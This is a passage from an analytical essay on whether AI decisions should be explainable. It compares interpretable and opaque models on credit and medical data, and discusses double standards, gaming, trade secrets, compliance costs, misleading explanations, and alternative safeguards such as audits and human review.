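COMPAS is an easy model to match, because experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data. More recent comparisons use stronger opaque models. Researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, which for credit is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares models on 24 real datasets in areas such as credit and health. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests models on loan defaults,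 including an experiment that makes defaults progressively rarer in six datasets.

| Test | Best opaque model | Interpretable models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 real datasets (Krishnamoorthy) | 0.909 | 0.908 for the best; 0.898–0.900 for compact ones |
| Loans, 15% in default (Baesens and colleagues) | 0.783 | 0.716 for logistic regression |
| Loans, 0.25% in default (Baesens and colleagues) | 0.718 | 0.689 for logistic regression |

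The best interpretable model in Krishnamoorthy's comparison was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. It almost matched the best opaque model, as Rudin would predict, but it had about 2,300 components on average. A lender could see how much each input contributed to a score, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. Models with about 135 components, few enough for a patient reader to get through, had an AUC roughly one percentage point lower.

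Baesens and colleagues found a larger gap, but they measured it against logistic regression, a simple weighted formula that is not the strongest interpretable method. Their most accurate opaque model, TabPFN-3, underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 main datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression had almost no average error. A bank might reasonably prefer TabPFN-3 for ranking applicants and logistic regression for estimating its total losses.

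TabPFN-3 is a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network trained on a huge collection of tables so that it can make predictions from a new one without retraining. Such models have widened the performance gap between interpretable and opaque models since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets, which uses chess-style ratings. An EBM scored 1,254, LightGBM, a conventional opaque model, scored 1,411, and the two best foundation models scored more than 1,940. In chess, a 700-point lead means winning about 98% of the time. However, the ratings count only wins, so a model that was always slightly better would also have a high rating.

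Sometimes a readable model does worse than an opaque one mainly in a few hard cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested readable rules for decisions about donated kidneys. The rules resolved 93.5% of cases, and their decisions were 9.1% more costly on average than those of an opaque model. In the cases with the most certainty, there was almost no extra cost. A hospital could therefore use rules for the clear cases and refer the rest to a doctor or a more complex model.

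Rudin proposes two possible laws. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The ban would depend on what counts as "equally well", since a company could argue that its opaque model was exempt because its AUC was 0.001 higher. The reporting rule would let a regulator decide whether the extra accuracy was worth having, but a company could make its model look better by testing the interpretable alternatives carelessly.

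Rudin's argument fails for large language models, because nobody has built an interpretable model that can read a medical history or answer questions as well as they do. An organisation can still limit what a language model decides. A bank could use one to extract an applicant's income from her payslips, then decide on the loan with a short formula. If the model misread €3,000 as €300, the applicant could see the mistake and correct it. This would not work for tasks such as marking an essay, where the judgement is about the text itself.

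### Human reasons are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. For example, a manager may sincerely say that she rejected a candidate for lack of experience when the deciding factor was a hobby she shared with his rival. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be.

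In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument because the second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. Evidence that judges do not know what influenced them could be a reason to ask for more transparency from judges.

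Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. One reason is scale. A prejudiced loan officer who handles 500 applications a year can do far less harm than a program that handles 500,000. Programs are also more uniform. An applicant whom one officer dislikes can try another bank, but if every bank buys the same score, they will all refuse her for the same reason.

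Uniformity also makes programs easier to test. An auditor can keep submitting pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex to a program, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the pattern. A program can therefore be more transparent than a person about overall patterns of discrimination, even if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

Human officials also differ from programs in legal responsibility. A court can question an official under oath, and a caseworker who invents a reason may lose her job. Neither is possible with a program, so the organisation that uses it has to be able to answer for the program's decisions.

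The comparison with people is a good argument against requiring a complete account of a neural network's calculation, since no law requires judges to provide a record of their brain activity. But it is a poor argument against requiring reasons for AI decisions, because the law often requires people to give reasons too. American lenders, for example, must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a program decided, so applying that duty to AI is not a double standard.

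### Gaming, security and trade secrets

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines objections to full transparency, including threats to privacy, damage to companies' competitive edge, and gaming, in which people adjust their behaviour to trick a system. These objections mainly concern publishing data or the algorithm. According to *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil*, an explanation does not need to describe the whole process. It can give the main factors, identify the ones that decided the result, or explain why similar cases had different results.

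| Information | How it helps a refused applicant | How others could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Her own data | She can correct mistakes | Hardly at all |
| The main factors in her case | She can dispute their accuracy or relevance | They could learn more by comparing many cases |
| The exact weights and threshold | She can check the calculation | A cheat could aim for the pass mark, and a competitor could copy the model |
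| The code and training data | Very little | A competitor could copy the product, and an attacker might find other people's data |

The exact weights are the hardest case. The lender's formula scored applicants on income, missed payments and years at an address, using a starting score and three weights. Four applicants who compared their data and exact scores could usually work out all four numbers by solving four equations. The lender could prevent this by telling applicants only the main factors, but then they could not check its arithmetic.

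Rudin doubts that the risk of people gaming a system is generally a good reason to keep it secret. If a credit score rewards people for paying off debts, those who do so to raise their score become better borrowers. This argument holds when people cannot easily change a factor without also changing what it is meant to measure. It often fails for fraud detection. If a benefits office looks for several claims from one internet address, a fraudster can use a different address, so the office has good reason to keep that criterion secret. But if it later accuses a claimant of hiding income, it has to tell her what income it thinks she hid. Similarly, a bank can keep the triggers for its security checks secret and still tell a customer which payment it blocked.

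Trade secrets are harder to protect when a model is simple enough to copy. Rudin acknowledges that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers switched to an interpretable model, and that some might not develop new technology if they had to reveal it. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. This would suit courts and welfare offices better than it would suit banks that compete with each other. For existing secrets, the Court of Justice's procedure offers a compromise, since it lets a regulator or court see the disputed information.

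### What compliance costs

In April 2021, the European Commission estimated that suppliers would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements of its proposed AI Act for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. Organisations that used such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, put the cost of setting up a quality-management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000.

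These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of explaining decisions because they cover many other duties, such as documentation and data quality, and predate Article 86.

Fixed costs are the main reason to worry about how mandatory explainability would affect small companies. Suppose software that produces accurate reasons costs €200,000, and each refusal letter costs another €1. A lender that refuses 50,000 people pays €5 per refusal, while one that refuses 500 pays €401. But the smaller lender can avoid this cost by using a simple scorecard, from which staff can read the reasons directly. The burden therefore falls mainly on small companies that want to use complex models.

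Interpretable models can also take longer to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". For tasks such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan, no method was consistently best, so developers may have to try several.

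Computing time may be a minor expense. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, choosing the settings for the slowest interpretable method took about two minutes, compared with eight seconds for the opaque models. A bigger problem is that many organisations have no analysts who can build interpretable models. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That may be true for society as a whole, but the company pays for the analyst, while refused applicants bear much of the harm from a flawed model.

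### False reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. A common explanation is a feature-attribution map, like those for the Covid-19 X-rays. If the map highlights an area where the doctor can see a shadow, she may feel more confident in the diagnosis. But the map does not show whether the model responded to the shadow or to something irrelevant in the same place. Rudin shows a photograph whose maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were essentially the same.

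Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring explainability and want developers to validate medical models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise, as in the experiments on over-reliance, and that doctors may mistake correlations for causes. Interpretable models carry similar risks. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a model that shows how much each input contributed to a prediction, but acknowledges that such tools can make people trust automated decisions more than they should.

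Other researchers, including Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations in medicine. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves, be more accurate when working with AI, and justify their decisions. Trials can test the first two benefits if they include cases in which the AI is wrong. The third also carries a risk, because a persuasive explanation can help a doctor justify a wrong diagnosis.

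The harm a misleading explanation can do depends on who uses it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. An engineer who looks at 1,000 maps can notice a suspicious pattern, such as the highlighted letters on those X-rays, and test whether the model relies on it. A false lead wastes some of the engineer's time, but a doctor who relies on one misleading map may give a patient the wrong treatment. Ghassemi's objection therefore counts against requiring an explanation for each diagnosis, but not against requiring developers to use explanations when they test a model.

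### Alternatives to explaining every decision

Critics of mandatory explainability have proposed other safeguards, which serve different aims.

| Alternative | Aim it serves | Aim it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | Finding out how often the system is right, and for whom | Telling a person why it refused her |
| Independent audits | Checking an organisation's claims and finding discrimination | Correcting a mistake in one person's file |
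| Justification of the decision rule | Letting the public judge whether the rule is fair | Showing that the organisation applied it correctly |
| Human review | Correcting an individual decision | Finding faults that affect people who do not appeal |
| Duties graded by stakes | Keeping costs in proportion to possible harm | Choosing the right safeguard for a particular decision |

*Outcome testing* compares a model's predictions with what later happened. Alex John London wants developers to test medical models against standard care before doctors use them, and hospitals to keep checking their accuracy. Regulators would limit each model to the tasks it had passed tests for. Developers should also report results separately for different patient groups. A model that is right for 95% of patients overall could be right for only half of a group that makes up 2% of them.

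*Independent audits* can go further, because an auditor with enough access can examine the data, the code and the developer's tests. But even an honest audit of 100,000 loan decisions could easily miss an error in one borrower's file.

Organisations can justify a decision rule even when the model is opaque. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes how they could explain the choices behind a model instead of its causal workings. They would say how they collected the data, which features they considered and left out, and what effects they expected. Such an account might have exposed the unlawful averaging in Robodebt, but it would not have revealed a typing mistake in someone's income.

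Human review needs to come with reasons. *The Right to Explanation in AI* discusses Quebec's Law 5, which applies to health and social services. A person can learn the main factors behind an automated decision on request, and must have the chance to present her case to someone who can review it. The law covers only decisions "based exclusively on automated processing", so it will not help a patient whose doctor used software advice to make the decision.

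Reviewing every refusal is expensive. If a lender refuses 50,000 people a year and each review takes 20 minutes, it needs about ten full-time reviewers. Reviewing only appeals would cost much less, but people who receive no reasons are less likely to appeal.

With *duties graded by stakes*, a regulator can require little explanation for a film recommendation and much more for a prison sentence. This is a sensible way to limit costs, but a law that simply required "more explainability" as the stakes rose would treat very different decisions in the same way.

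### A cancer scan and a benefits decision

A missed cancer and a wrongly stopped benefit can both ruin someone's life, but they call for different safeguards.

Suppose 100,000 women have a breast scan and 600 of them have cancer. An opaque model finds 540 of the cancers. An interpretable model finds 480 and flags the same number of healthy women. Requiring the interpretable model would mean missing 60 more cancers in exchange for explanations that few of the women could use. A woman whose scan is wrongly cleared has no information of her own to dispute the result, and a biopsy can correct the mistake if a scan is wrongly flagged.

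These women need evidence that the model works. The developer should test it in clinical trials and report results separately for groups such as women with dense breast tissue, whose cancers are harder to see. Hospitals should also follow up the women it cleared, to count the cancers it missed. Engineers may still use explanations to look for hidden faults.

A benefits office has less reason to use an opaque model, because legislators have already written down who qualifies. If a model decides 97% of 100,000 cases correctly, 3,000 people receive the wrong decision, and no test comparable to a biopsy will identify them. Whether a decision is correct depends on the law and on the claimant's circumstances, which she may know better than the office does. If the office writes that it will stop her payments because she lives with a partner who earns €2,500 a month, she can prove that he moved out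 in March. The office should therefore have to tell her the facts and the rule it relied on before it stops the payments, and let her reply to someone who can change the decision.

The right safeguard also depends on how an organisation uses its model. The benefits office, like the tax office in the earlier example, could use an opaque model only to choose which cases to check, provided that auditors tested it for discrimination. If a hospital used its cancer model to decide which patients to treat first, it would owe them a justification for the order, because an accurate prediction of who has cancer does not determine who should wait.
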